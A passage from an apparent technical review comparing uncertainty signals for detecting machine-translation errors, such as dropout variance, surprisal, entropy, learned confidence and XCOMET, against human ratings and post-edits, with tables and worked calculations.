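| Sigmoid head, mostly frequent tokens as negatives | 0.521 | 0.209 |
| Same, with dominant tokens excluded | 0.588 | 0.508 |

When the negatives were random tokens, nearly every translation scored close to 1, because most random tokens are so obviously wrong that the layer learned little from rejecting them. Excluding the dominant tokens made a large difference for the large model and a smaller one for the small model.

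The average correlation with human ratings of biomedical translations was 0.325 for the sigmoid head, 0.314 for boosted probability and 0.098 for word probability. COMET Kiwi, a trained quality estimator, reached 0.197. On general texts closer to its training data, COMET Kiwi correlated much better than the sigmoid head, at 0.377 compared with 0.217.

The extra layer adds about 2% to the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, but 31% to the large model in the table, which has a big vocabulary for its size. It also depends on the original probabilities to identify good alternatives. If the model often treats "bank" and "bench" as interchangeable, the rule will keep "bank" out of the negatives in the sentences where the new layer should learn to reject it.

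Dinh and Niehues also scored individual words on the same hand-labelled data as in 2025, this time using binary cross-entropy. This loss averages −log q over the right words and −log(1 − q) over the wrong ones, so lower is better. For the large model, the loss was 1.362 with word probability, 0.829 with boosting and 0.329 with the sigmoid head. A trained estimator scored 0.332.

Cross-entropy depends on calibration as well as ranking, and some of the improvement must come from no longer giving very low scores to good words. These figures therefore do not show that the sigmoid head found the errors. If 10% of the words were wrong, giving every word a score of 0.90 would produce a loss of 0.325 without distinguishing any word from any other. If 20% were wrong, the best constant score would produce a loss of 0.50.

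### Good calibration, bad ranking

To flag errors, a signal only has to rank wrong words below right ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) treats this as a separate task from calibration. Two invented signals, each scoring 100 words of which five are wrong, show how far the two can diverge:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every word | 0 | 0.5 |
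| 0.35 for every right word, 0.15 for every wrong word | 0.625 | 1 |

The first signal has perfect calibration and is useless for finding errors. The second has terrible calibration and finds all of them.

Marashian and colleagues found a milder version of this in real translations. When they rescaled entropy to serve as a confidence score, its ECE was 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama3-70B, at most about half that of word probability. But its F1 for finding errors was 0.13 with both models, compared with 0.12 for word probability.

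The rescaling may explain the low ECE. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, entropy can reach about 17 bits. If the researchers divided by this maximum, even a token that shares its probability with seven alternatives (an entropy of 2.85 bits) would get a confidence of 0.83. Nearly every word would then score high, and because nearly every word in the data is right, the ECE would be low.

Improving calibration therefore does not necessarily improve error detection. A correction can change the words' scores without changing their ranking, just as converting probability to surprisal does.

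Temperature scaling, a common correction, is less predictable. It raises every probability in a distribution to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Kumar and Sarawagi note that this preserves the order of the candidates at one step. It can still reverse the order of two words at different positions in a translation, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other candidates. For example, one word might have a probability of 0.50 and a single alternative at 0.50, while another has a probability of 0.55 and nine alternatives at 0.05 each. With T = 2, the first stays at 0.50 and the second falls to 0.27, so the second word becomes the more likely to be flagged as a mistake.

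Researchers disagree about whether such changes help, even for simple classification. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites Zhu and colleagues' claim that most calibration methods make right and wrong predictions harder to separate, but argues that suitable methods can help in certain tasks. For translation, Wang, Tu and colleagues reduced the English–German ECE from 14.26 to 5.07 by changing the training targets to penalise high confidence more. BLEU rose by only 0.11, and they did not test whether the new probabilities were any better at separating wrong words from correct ones.

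## Tests against human ratings of whole sentences

The calibration studies tested only word probability. In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues tested both probability and dropout variance on the same translations. They measured how closely each followed professional translators' ratings of whole sentences. Variance did worse than plain probability in all six language pairs.

### Six language pairs

The sentences came from Wikipedia and were 50 to 150 characters long. The models that translated them were trained on anywhere from 564,000 sentence pairs, for Nepali–English, to 23.7 million, for English–German. Three translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. If their ratings spanned more than 30 points, another rater replaced the one furthest from the rest. Translators from a second company then added three more ratings for each test sentence. To correct for harsh and lenient raters, the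 researchers standardised each person's scores before averaging them.

Each test set had 1,000 sentences. The dropout signals used 30 passes at a dropout rate of 0.3, the same as in training. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings for TP (the average log-probability in one ordinary pass), D-TP (the mean of TP over the dropout passes), D-Var (the variance of TP over those passes) and D-Lex-Sim (the similarity between translations written with dropout on). The sign of D-Var is reversed, so a higher number is better in every column.

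| Language pair | Average rating | TP | D-TP | D-Var | D-Lex-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.307 | 0.513 |
| Nepali–English | 37.7 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.299 | 0.600 |
| Estonian–English | 64.4 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.356 | 0.612 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.332 | 0.669 |
| English–German | 84.8 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.313 |

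The dropout mean scored higher than plain probability for every language pair, by 0.05 to 0.16. Dropout variance scored only 0.03 below plain probability for English–Chinese but more than 0.3 below it for Romanian–English. The dropout mean was close to the better of two quality estimators trained on human ratings, scoring slightly higher for Estonian and Nepali but 0.07 lower for Romanian.

Sent-Std, the spread of the log-probabilities within a sentence, needs only one pass instead of the dropout mean's thirty. It did about as well as the dropout mean for English–German (0.264) and English–Chinese (0.301), but much worse for Estonian–English (0.471 against 0.642).

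D-TP correlates better with the human ratings than TP does. Fomicheva and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary probabilities are poorly calibrated, but a correlation does not measure calibration.

### The dropout mean already contains some variance

D-TP is an average of logarithms, and this makes it sensitive to instability. If a token's probability has mean m and variance Var(p) over the passes, then for small fluctuations:

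$$\overline{\log p} \;\approx\; \log m - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{2m^2}$$

The last term is about half the surprisal variance. In the earlier table of invented words, word B had a mean probability of 0.65, which has a logarithm of −0.43, but its average log-probability was −0.52. The difference of 0.09 is a penalty that arises because the word's probability varied between 0.30 and 0.90. Word C had a steady probability and almost no penalty.

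The success of D-TP therefore does not show that instability is uninformative. Some of its lead over TP may come from this penalty, and some from dropout lowering the average probability of doubtful words. Scoring each sentence with the logarithm of each token's mean probability could separate the two effects, but Fomicheva and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Why the variance did badly

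The paper's explanation for the poor result is that variance doesn't measure the probability itself. If a translation has an average log-probability of −2 in every pass, the model is giving it a very low probability, yet its D-Var is zero, the best possible score. D-Combo, which combines the mean and the variance in the questionable formula discussed earlier, also did worse than plain probability in all six pairs.

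Sentence length may have made matters worse. When tokens vary independently, averaging over more of them cancels more of the variation. A ten-token translation whose tokens each have a surprisal variance of 0.10 has a D-Var of 0.010. A 30-token translation with a higher surprisal variance of 0.25 per token has a D-Var of about 0.008, so it looks steadier. The Wikipedia sentences varied threefold in length, enough for this to matter.

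The Pearson correlation may also have understated how closely D-Var tracks human ratings. It measures how well a straight line fits the data, whereas variances tend to cluster near zero with a few very large values. Zhang, Frey and Bansal (2021), in *ChrEnTranslate*, show how much the scale of a signal can matter. They scored translations between Cherokee and English by average log-probability and by the exponential of that average. The two scores rank translations identically, but their correlations with human ratings were 0.37 and 0.59 for Cherokee–English, and 0.52 and 0.44 for English–Cherokee. Taking the logarithm of D-Var might have raised its correlations too, but Fomicheva and colleagues report neither a rescaled version nor a rank correlation.

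### Agreement among dropout translations

D-Lex-Sim was the best signal for Sinhala and Nepali, the two languages with the least training data. It compares every pair of dropout translations using Meteor, an automatic measure of how similar two translations are. With 30 translations, that makes 435 comparisons. D-Lex-Sim was close behind the dropout mean for Estonian, Romanian and Chinese, but it did worse than plain probability for English–German.

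Part of the reason may be that sentences differ in how many good translations they have. Fomicheva and colleagues note that D-Lex-Sim reflects both the source's ambiguity and the model's uncertainty. If a sentence has ten good translations, the dropout versions may differ a lot without any being wrong. Such harmless variation matters less when many translations are terrible, as with Nepali, than when nearly all are good, as with German.

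D-Lex-Sim also compares the dropout versions only with one another, not with the translation the user receives. A user who learned that these versions disagreed would know that the sentence was risky, but not which of its words to check.

### Does this contradict the back-translation result?

Wang and colleagues had found in 2019 that variance improved training with synthetic data and probability harmed it. Fomicheva and colleagues mention the contrast in a footnote and attribute it to "an essential difference" between that task and quality estimation. That may be right, but the task is only one of several things that changed:

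| | Wang and colleagues (2019) | Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the signal | weighting synthetic training data | predicting translation quality |
| Unit | words and sentences | sentences |
| Variance of | probability | average log-probability of the sentence |
| Measure of success | BLEU of the newly trained model | correlation with human ratings |

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because neither found sentence-level variance very useful. Word-level weights produced most of the gain in the 2019 study, and sentence-level weights added little. Fomicheva and colleagues did not test single words, leaving that to future work.

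A signal can misrank whole sentences and still pick out the wrong words within each one. Suppose a ten-token translation has one wrong word with a surprisal variance of 0.30 and nine right words with variances of 0.10 each. Another has five wrong words with variances of 0.05 each and five right words with variances of 0.01 each. Within each translation, variance ranks every wrong word above every right one. But if the tokens vary independently, D-Var is 0.012 for the first translation and 0.003 for the second, so it ranks the second as better even though half its words are wrong.

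The 2020 result is good evidence against using D-Var to decide which translations need an editor. It doesn't refute the 2019 claim that confidence scores based on variance are low for wrong words, because testing that claim requires labels on individual words.

### Other systems and longer training

Fomicheva and colleagues also checked whether the link between probability and quality depends on the translation system. They translated 400 of the Estonian test sentences with several variants of their model and had people rate the results:

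| System and signal | Correlation with ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four models, plain probability | 0.538 | 61.19 |
| Standard model, sampling, plain probability | 0.533 | 42.02 |
| Standard model, beam search, dropout mean | 0.526 | 58.88 |
| Older recurrent network, plain probability | 0.502 | 43.63 |
| Standard model, beam search, plain probability | 0.482 | 58.88 |
| Mixture of experts, plain probability | 0.449 | 51.20 |
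| Standard model, diverse beam search, plain probability | 0.424 | 55.12 |

The ensemble averaged the probabilities of four models trained from different random starting weights. It gave the best translations and the best correlation with human ratings. Dropout does something similar with one trained model, and Fomicheva and colleagues recommend either method.

With 400 sentences, a correlation near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the order of the top few rows could easily change. The comparison between the dropout mean and plain probability under beam search is more reliable than the others because both signals scored the same translations. Its result also agrees with the larger test.

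Sampling produced much worse translations than beam search, but their probabilities tracked quality better. Fomicheva and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that sampling gives better calibrated probabilities. A simpler explanation may be that sampling sometimes picks a very improbable word, and when that word is a mistake, its low probability marks it. Beam search avoids such words, so its remaining mistakes more often have high probabilities.

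Training for longer can also weaken the signal. Fomicheva and colleagues trained the Estonian model for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and checked it after each one. Translation quality levelled off, but the correlation between probability and quality kept falling, so a developer who looks only at translation quality could miss the problem. Once a model predicts most of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. This test used Meteor scores instead of human ratings, so it is weaker evidence of how people would judge the translations.

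### Repetitions with other translation models

Lu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2022, using human ratings from a public quality-estimation competition. They trained their own models on the data behind the competition's translation systems and force-decoded the supplied translations. The dropout mean again used 30 passes:

| Language pair | Plain probability | Dropout mean | Learned confidence |
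|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.514 | 0.583 | 0.557 |
| Romanian–English | 0.529 | 0.553 | 0.569 |
| English–German | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.218 |
| English–Chinese | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.293 |

The dropout mean beat plain probability in all four pairs, but by at most about half the 2020 margin. This may be because each model scored translations produced by a different model. Lu and colleagues' learned confidence score, which needs only one pass, did better than the dropout mean in three of the four pairs. Lu and colleagues did not test variance.

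Dropout helped even less with a stronger translation system. In *Data Troubles in Sentence Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Chelba, Kazawa and colleagues (2020) used an English–Spanish model trained on about 2 billion sentences. They trained a classifier on inputs from the model's decoder to predict whether annotators would rate a translation "good" or "needs work". They then added the mean and variance of each token's log-probability over 8, 16 or 32 dropout passes, so the classifier could learn how to use the variance.

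They measured the share of good translations the classifier could identify while keeping its "good" labels right 95% of the time, or 90% for the stricter professional labels. Each cell gives the result on the development set, then on the test set:

| Inputs | Non-expert labels | Professional labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability only | 0.06 / 0.42 | 0.01 / 0.08 |
| Decoder features | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
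| Decoder features and dropout | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.26 |

With non-expert labels, dropout helped on one set and hurt on the other. With professional labels, the gain on the test set was only 0.01. These figures are noisy, as the jump from 0.06 to 0.42 for the simplest classifier shows. Chelba and colleagues conclude only that dropout could be marginally useful with professional labels. Their experiment suggests that dropout adds little when a trained classifier already uses the decoder's internal state, but it does not compare dropout with probability directly.

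The choice of raters made a bigger difference than dropout did. Non-experts accepted 89% of the test translations as good, while professionals accepted only 59% of the same translations.

For their Cherokee system, Zhang and colleagues rejected dropout because repeated passes would make an online translator too slow. They instead used an ensemble of three models and showed users its typical probability per token as a rating out of five stars. This score correlated with human ratings at 0.59 and 0.44 in the two translation directions, compared with 0.53 and 0.38 for an estimator they had trained to predict BLEU. But one person had rated only 50 translations in each direction, so the true value behind the 0.59 could plausibly lie between about 0.37 and 0.75. When experts later rated translations on the website, the correlations were 0.43 into English and 0.21 into Cherokee.

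### Comparisons with newer models

Each model in the 2020 study translated a single language pair. Recent comparisons often use large language models, and their repeated runs usually come from sampling several translations with dropout turned off. A method with "Monte Carlo" in its name does not necessarily use dropout.

In 2025, Dinh and Niehues tested one-pass signals against human ratings, using two translation models to score English–German output from the best and worst systems in a 2022 competition. For the larger model, the average correlations with the ratings were 0.067 for sequence probability, 0.235 for entropy and 0.258 for boosted probability, compared with 0.328 for a trained estimator. Sequence probability was again not corrected for length, so its low figure is not comparable with those for TP. Boosted probability correlated much more strongly with the ratings on the worst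 system's translations (0.338) than on the best system's (0.178).

In their 2026 study, the researchers drew ten translations of each sentence and computed an entropy from the probabilities of the whole sequences. On English–German translations by the language model Tower, this entropy had a correlation of 0.093 with automatic quality scores, lower than the 0.148 for the plain product of probabilities from one pass. With a second model, OLMo, the figures were 0.106 and 0.195.

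Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, had more success by combining the two kinds of information. They multiply an uncertainty score for the translation the user receives by its average dissimilarity to M sampled alternatives:

$$u = u_{\text{one pass}} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1 - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the similarity in meaning between the translation and alternative i, from 0 to 1. Unlike D-Lex-Sim, the score depends on the actual translation, so it can distinguish a typical output from an odd one.

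They graded the signals by prediction-rejection ratio. This measures how much the average quality of the remaining translations rises as the most uncertain ones are discarded, with 0 for random discarding and 1 for a perfect ranking. The results for French–English and German–English combined were:

| Signal | Llama | Mistral | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.376 | 0.252 | 0.381 |
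| Perplexity | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.589 |
| Sampling entropy, corrected for length | 0.429 | 0.489 | 0.424 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.342 | 0.425 | 0.386 |
| Perplexity × dissimilarity | 0.617 | 0.745 | 0.648 |

Perplexity is the exponential of −TP, so it ranks translations exactly as TP does. Average probability therefore beat both sampling signals in the table, and adding agreement with the samples improved it further.

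The ranking of methods can change with the model. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), sequence probability scored 0.50 on German–English translations by the model Stable LM 2, compared with 0.47 for the similarity of sampled translations and 0.38 for perplexity. On French–English, the similarity score was highest at 0.37, compared with 0.34 for sequence probability and 0.31 for perplexity.

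Length may cause some of this inconsistency. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that sequence probability makes long translations look worse, while perplexity overcorrects and makes them look better. Automatic measures of translation quality hardly depended on length. Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty u from length L, then subtract the prediction:

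$$u' = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

For translation, fitting the line used to correct for length requires no quality ratings. The reported improvements are consistent across several signals, including ones already corrected for length. Dropout variance was not among those signals, but the same correction could remove the advantage it gives to long sentences.

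## Tests against human labels of individual words

Researchers need labels on individual words to test whether a signal picks out the wrong words within a sentence. Lu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2022, and Sarti and colleagues ran a much larger one in 2025. In both, a dropout signal beat plain probability, by a wide margin in the first and a narrow one in the second.

### Two students and 250 sentences

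Lu and colleagues used their own model to translate 250 randomly chosen Chinese sentences into English, and two graduate students marked every English word OK or BAD. The results, in percent:

| Signal | AUROC | AUPR | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 72.59 | 97.49 | 32.30 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.52 | 99.23 | 20.80 |
| Learned confidence | 85.89 | 99.07 | 20.40 |

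AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is nearly the same as average precision. At one cutoff, the share of correct words flagged equals the share of wrong words missed. The equal error rate is that shared value, so lower is better.

The AUPR figures look almost perfect because Lu and colleagues treated correct words as the positive class, and most words were correct. A random signal would get an AUPR equal to the share of correct words. Lu and colleagues don't report that share, but if the scores roughly follow bell curves, the AUROC and AUPR figures together imply that about 5% of the words were wrong.

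AUROC does not depend on which group is the target, and by that measure dropout leads probability by 14 points. In 1,000 words with 50 errors, the cutoffs with equal error rates would give these flags:

| Signal | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 34 | 307 | 10% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| Learned confidence | 40 | 194 | 17% |

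Dropout is clearly better than probability here, but five out of six flags would still be false alarms. At about 22 words per sentence, the test probably contained around 280 wrong words. That is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for dropout's 14-point lead, but not for the 0.6-point gap between dropout and learned confidence.

Lu and colleagues do not say whether their word-level dropout score is a mean or a variance. Their sentence-level dropout scores are means, so a mean seems more likely. If so, the result supports averaging over dropout passes rather than using their variance.

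The probability baseline may also have been at a disadvantage because the highest softmax probability, as usually defined, belongs to the most likely token at each step, which is not always the token in the translation. If beam search picks a token with a probability of 0.20 when another had 0.70, the baseline records 0.70 and misses the chosen token's low probability. Beam search usually picks the most likely token, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

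### Learning when to ask for a hint

The learned confidence score c did as well as dropout with a single pass. As described earlier, c decides how much of the correct answer the training software reveals to the model, and a penalty of −λ log c discourages low values. Lu and colleagues call the revealed answers hints. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the total loss for that token is:

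$$-\log\bigl(1 - c(1-p)\bigr) - \lambda \log c$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of c with the lowest loss:

$$c^{*} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}\right)$$

A hint therefore lowers the total loss only when p is below 1/(1 + λ). Lu and colleagues start λ at 30 and reduce it exponentially. The threshold is 0.03 at first, so the model has to learn to translate without hints. By the end of the 150,000 training steps for Chinese–English, λ is about 1.1 and the threshold is 0.48. A correct token with a probability of 0.10 would then have an ideal c of 0.57.

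The small network that outputs c does not receive p or the correct answer as input. It has to learn which internal states of the decoder tend to precede a poor prediction, so c can be low even for a word that the model gives a high probability.

Lu and colleagues trained this network alongside the translation model. They offered hints for only half of each training batch so that the model wouldn't rely on them instead of learning difficult examples. They also computed c from the lower three of the decoder's six layers. When they used the top layer both to compute c and to predict words, translation got worse with wide beam searches. English–German BLEU fell from 27.31 with four partial translations to 25.6 with 100, while the ordinary model's score rose by 0.5.

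The main practical drawback is that, unlike with dropout, a developer must plan for this score before training the model.

Lu and colleagues also tested artificial errors. They replaced words in German–English training data with random vocabulary entries, trained models on the result, and tried to separate the corrupted examples from the clean ones. The AUROC was 92% to 95% for model probability, depending on the amount of noise, and 95% to 97% for learned confidence. These errors are much easier to find because random words rarely fit their context, unlike most of a translation model's own mistakes.

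### Disagreement within an ensemble

Malinin and Gales compared total uncertainty with disagreement between models, using ensembles of separately trained networks instead of dropout. Their word-level test covers only speech recognition. They consider error labels on tokens "ill-posed for translation", because a valid synonym or change of word order would count as a mistake.

They trained six speech models on recordings of people reading books aloud. Software aligned each machine transcript with the correct one and marked every substituted or inserted token as an error. The table gives AUPR in percent, this time with the errors as the target:

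| Recordings | Chance | Token probability | Output entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, clear | 3.8 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 32.7 |
| Books, difficult | 10.2 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| Meetings | 41.2 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 |

Token probability and entropy come from the ensemble's averaged predictions, while mutual information measures how much the six models disagree. The averaged probability of the written token was the best signal on all three sets. Two other measures of disagreement did worse than mutual information.

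This counts against variance, but it may not carry over to translation. Variance should have an advantage when competing synonyms lower the probability of a good word in a translation, but transcripts have few such synonyms.

Malinin and Gales tested whole translated sentences, using ensembles of ten models. Total uncertainty had a prediction-rejection ratio of 45.8% for English–German and 39.0% for English–French, compared with 28.9% and 32.4% for the best disagreement measure. However, they judged quality by each sentence's BLEU score, which also penalises good synonyms, so a signal scores higher if it treats those synonyms as errors.

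### Three models and their edited translations

Sarti and colleagues tested surprisal variance directly. They used existing labels for the output of three translation models:

| | DivEMT | QE4PE | WMT24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya23 |
| Parameters | 0.68 billion | 3.3 billion | 35 billion |
| Directions | English to Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | English to Dutch, Italian | English to Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian; Czech to Ukrainian |
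| Texts | wiki articles | social media posts, biomedical abstracts | news, social media, speech |
| Labels | one set of post-edits per language | six sets of post-edits per language | one set of marked errors per direction |
| Labelled segments | 2,580 | 3,888 | 5,124 |

Each model force-decoded its own translations, and the two with dropout layers made ten stochastic passes. Average precision was as follows:

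| Signal | DivEMT | QE4PE | WMT24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Output entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Mean surprisal over dropout passes | 0.43 | 0.24 | – |
| Surprisal variance over dropout passes | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |

Surprisal variance scored highest of the ten signals that needed no human labels, on both datasets where Sarti and colleagues could compute it. Their appendix rounds its DivEMT score, an average of 0.475 across six languages, to 0.48. Signals taken from deeper inside the models did worse. The layer at which the final choice of token first emerged scored 0.39 and 0.20, and the average spread of the model's attention scored 0.37 and 0.18, barely above chance.

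These results reverse the sentence-level findings of 2020, when the dropout mean beat plain probability and the dropout variance did worse. For single words, averaging over passes hardly changed the ranking. Mean surprisal is higher when a word's probability varies between passes, but only slightly. For "sal" in the Google Maps example, which had an unusually high surprisal variance of 0.59, the increase would be about 0.3, while the surprisals of words in the same sentence often differ by several units.

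### Eighteen small wins

The advantage of surprisal variance over ordinary surprisal was small but very consistent. Sarti and colleagues give separate scores for the six DivEMT languages and the twelve QE4PE editors, and variance came out ahead on all 18 sets of labels. These are the average precisions for DivEMT:

| Language | Random | Surprisal | Output entropy | Surprisal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
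| Italian | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Dutch | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Turkish | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Vietnamese | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ukrainian | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Variance scored higher than surprisal on all 18 sets, by 0.01 to 0.06 and by about 0.04 on average. Surprisal scored 0.12 and variance 0.13 for the Dutch editor who changed the fewest tokens, compared with 0.41 and 0.45 for the Dutch editor who changed the most.

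The eighteen wins out of eighteen come from only eight separate sets of translations, six from one model and two from another, so they are weaker evidence than eighteen independent wins would be. The six editors for each QE4PE language corrected the same translations, so the signals had the same values each time and only the labels changed. Even so, if the signals were equally good, eight wins out of eight would happen by luck only once in 256 tries.

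With mBART-50, entropy tied with variance for Turkish and Vietnamese and was at most 0.03 behind for the other DivEMT languages. A developer using that model could therefore get most of variance's improvement over surprisal by computing entropy from a single ordinary pass. With NLLB, though, entropy did no better than surprisal on average, and variance did better than entropy for every editor.

These wins are limited evidence that surprisal variance detects errors better, because both datasets with dropout scores use post-edits as labels, and post-edits include many changes of wording that correct no error. WMT24 is the only dataset with directly marked errors, but its translations come from Aya23, which has no dropout layers, so Sarti and colleagues did not test surprisal variance on marked errors. It might be better than surprisal at finding mistakes, or only at predicting what an editor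 will change.

A team that included some of the same researchers had already chosen surprisal variance to highlight suspect words in a trial with professional translators, and the QE4PE translations come from that trial. A signal selected on one dataset tends to look good on overlapping data. Highlights can cause a more direct bias because they influence what people change, so Sarti and colleagues used only the editors who had worked without them.

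### How many of the flags would be right

An average precision of 0.39 for Italian DivEMT is hard to picture, but Sarti and colleagues also report that surprisal variance has a precision of 34% at its best cutoff. Its F1 there is 0.46, which implies a recall of about 70%. They give the same kind of figures for XCOMET, a trained detector that marks each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. In 1,000 tokens, of which editors would change 250, the results would be roughly:

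| Detector | Tokens flagged | Correct flags | Edited tokens missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal variance, best cutoff | 520 | 180 | 70 |
| XCOMET-XL | 160 | 80 | 170 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 110 | 65 | 185 |

At its best cutoff, surprisal variance flags about half the text, which would do little to help someone decide where to look. A stricter cutoff would give fewer, more accurate flags but miss more edits. XCOMET flags too little, missing at least two thirds of the tokens that editors changed. Sarti and colleagues warn that these misses could be harmful if translators assume that unmarked words are safe.

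Best F1 is biased upward because it uses the best cutoff for the test data. In a study of large language models, Marashian and colleagues found that word probability had an average F1 of 0.12 for both models when they chose the cutoff on 100 separate sentences per language. With the best cutoff for the test data, the average was 0.13 for one model and 0.14 for the other. This bias is about as large as surprisal variance's lead over surprisal in best F1, which was 0.01 on DivEMT and 0.02 on QE4PE. But the bias affects both signals, so it does not by itself explain the lead.

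### A trained detector with and without its probabilities

By average precision, surprisal variance beat both versions of XCOMET on DivEMT and QE4PE, even though XCOMET had learned from human ratings and marked errors. The reason is mostly technical. XCOMET normally gives a yes or no for each token, so all its flagged tokens tie for first place and all the others tie for last. With precision P, recall R and a share s of wrong tokens, such a detector has an average precision of:

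$$\text{AP} = R\,P + (1-R)\,s$$

For XCOMET-XXL on Italian, 0.26 × 0.60 + 0.74 × 0.25 gives 0.34, the value Sarti and colleagues report. Even if all the model's flags were correct, its low recall would keep its score below 0.45.

Sarti and colleagues removed this handicap by adding up the probabilities XCOMET gives to minor, major and critical errors and ranking the tokens by the sum:

| Detector | DivEMT | QE4PE | WMT24 |
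|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL, yes or no | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET-XL, probabilities | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| XCOMET-XXL, yes or no | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET-XXL, probabilities | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Best signal without labels | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

When its probabilities are used, XCOMET clearly beats every signal from the translation models. The gap between it and surprisal variance is about twice the gap between surprisal variance and plain surprisal. The trained detector may also need less computation, since ten passes through NLLB, which has 3.3 billion parameters, probably take more than one pass through XCOMET-XL, which has 3.5 billion.

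Sarti and colleagues also measured how well human editors predict one another. They treated each editor's changes as flags and compared them with the changes of the other five:

| QE4PE | Average precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal variance | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| XCOMET-XXL, probabilities | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Average human editor | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The average editor had a higher F1 than either XCOMET or surprisal variance, even though both were scored at their best possible cutoffs. On average precision, XCOMET scored higher than a human editor and surprisal variance scored slightly lower than one. F1 is the fairer comparison because it judges flags at a single cutoff. The editors' changes are yes-or-no flags, so the formula above lowers their average precision too.

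Because the editors agreed so little, even a perfect error detector would score poorly against many of them.

### Counting how many editors changed a word

Sarti and colleagues had six editors per language, so they could replace the yes-or-no labels with a count of how many editors changed each token. In the Google Maps sentence, all six changed "salto" ("jump") and five changed "devono" ("must"), the two words on which surprisal variance had peaked.

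Over the full dataset, the signals correlated more strongly with edit counts as Sarti and colleagues added more editors. The correlation rose faster for surprisal variance than for the other strong signals, and with several editors it exceeded that of the yes-or-no version of XCOMET. The researchers suggest that the model's uncertainty might help anticipate disagreement between people.

Part of the rise is what one would expect from any signal, because adding editors averages out their personal habits. If a signal has a correlation r with each editor's labels, and any two editors' labels have a correlation ρ, the correlation with the total count from k editors is:

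$$r_k = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With ρ = 0.25, a correlation of 0.20 with one editor becomes 0.33 with six, although the signal has not changed. The formula applies to Pearson correlation, while Sarti and colleagues used rank correlation, but the effect should be similar. Adding editors multiplies every correlation by the same factor. This could make a strong signal's line steeper than a weak one's but would not normally make one signal overtake another, so the overtaking is more interesting than the rise.

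Surprisal variance tends to be higher for words that more editors would change, but this correlation does not show that it predicts disagreement among editors. When all six editors change a word, they agree completely that it should change, and they disagree most when only three do. Testing whether surprisal variance predicts disagreement would require comparing it with how evenly the editors split.

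The counts also make the evaluation more reliable. With only one set of labels, the confidence intervals of the best signals largely overlapped, so a different editor could have changed how the signals ranked. For this reason, Sarti and colleagues recommend collecting several sets of labels.

### Asking a large language model how sure it is

Many large language models lack dropout layers, so their developers have to rely on other signals. For Aya23, entropy was the best label-free signal that Sarti and colleagues tried, but its performance varied widely by translation direction. For Czech–Ukrainian, its average precision was 0.20, compared with 0.14 for surprisal and 0.05 for chance. For English–Japanese, entropy and surprisal both scored 0.03, compared with 0.02 for chance.

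Marashian and colleagues tested another option in June 2026, which was to ask the model. Aya23 and Llama3-70B each received their own earlier translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, without being told whose they were, and had to judge them in one of five ways:

- list the doubtful parts of the translation
- give each word a number from 0 to 1
- give each word one of six grades, from "very uncertain" to "very certain"
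- give each token a number
- give each token a grade

These are the averages over the five languages, scored against marked errors, with F1 at a cutoff chosen on separate sentences:

| Signal | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | AUROC, Aya23 | AUROC, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Output entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
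| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Number per word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Grade per word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
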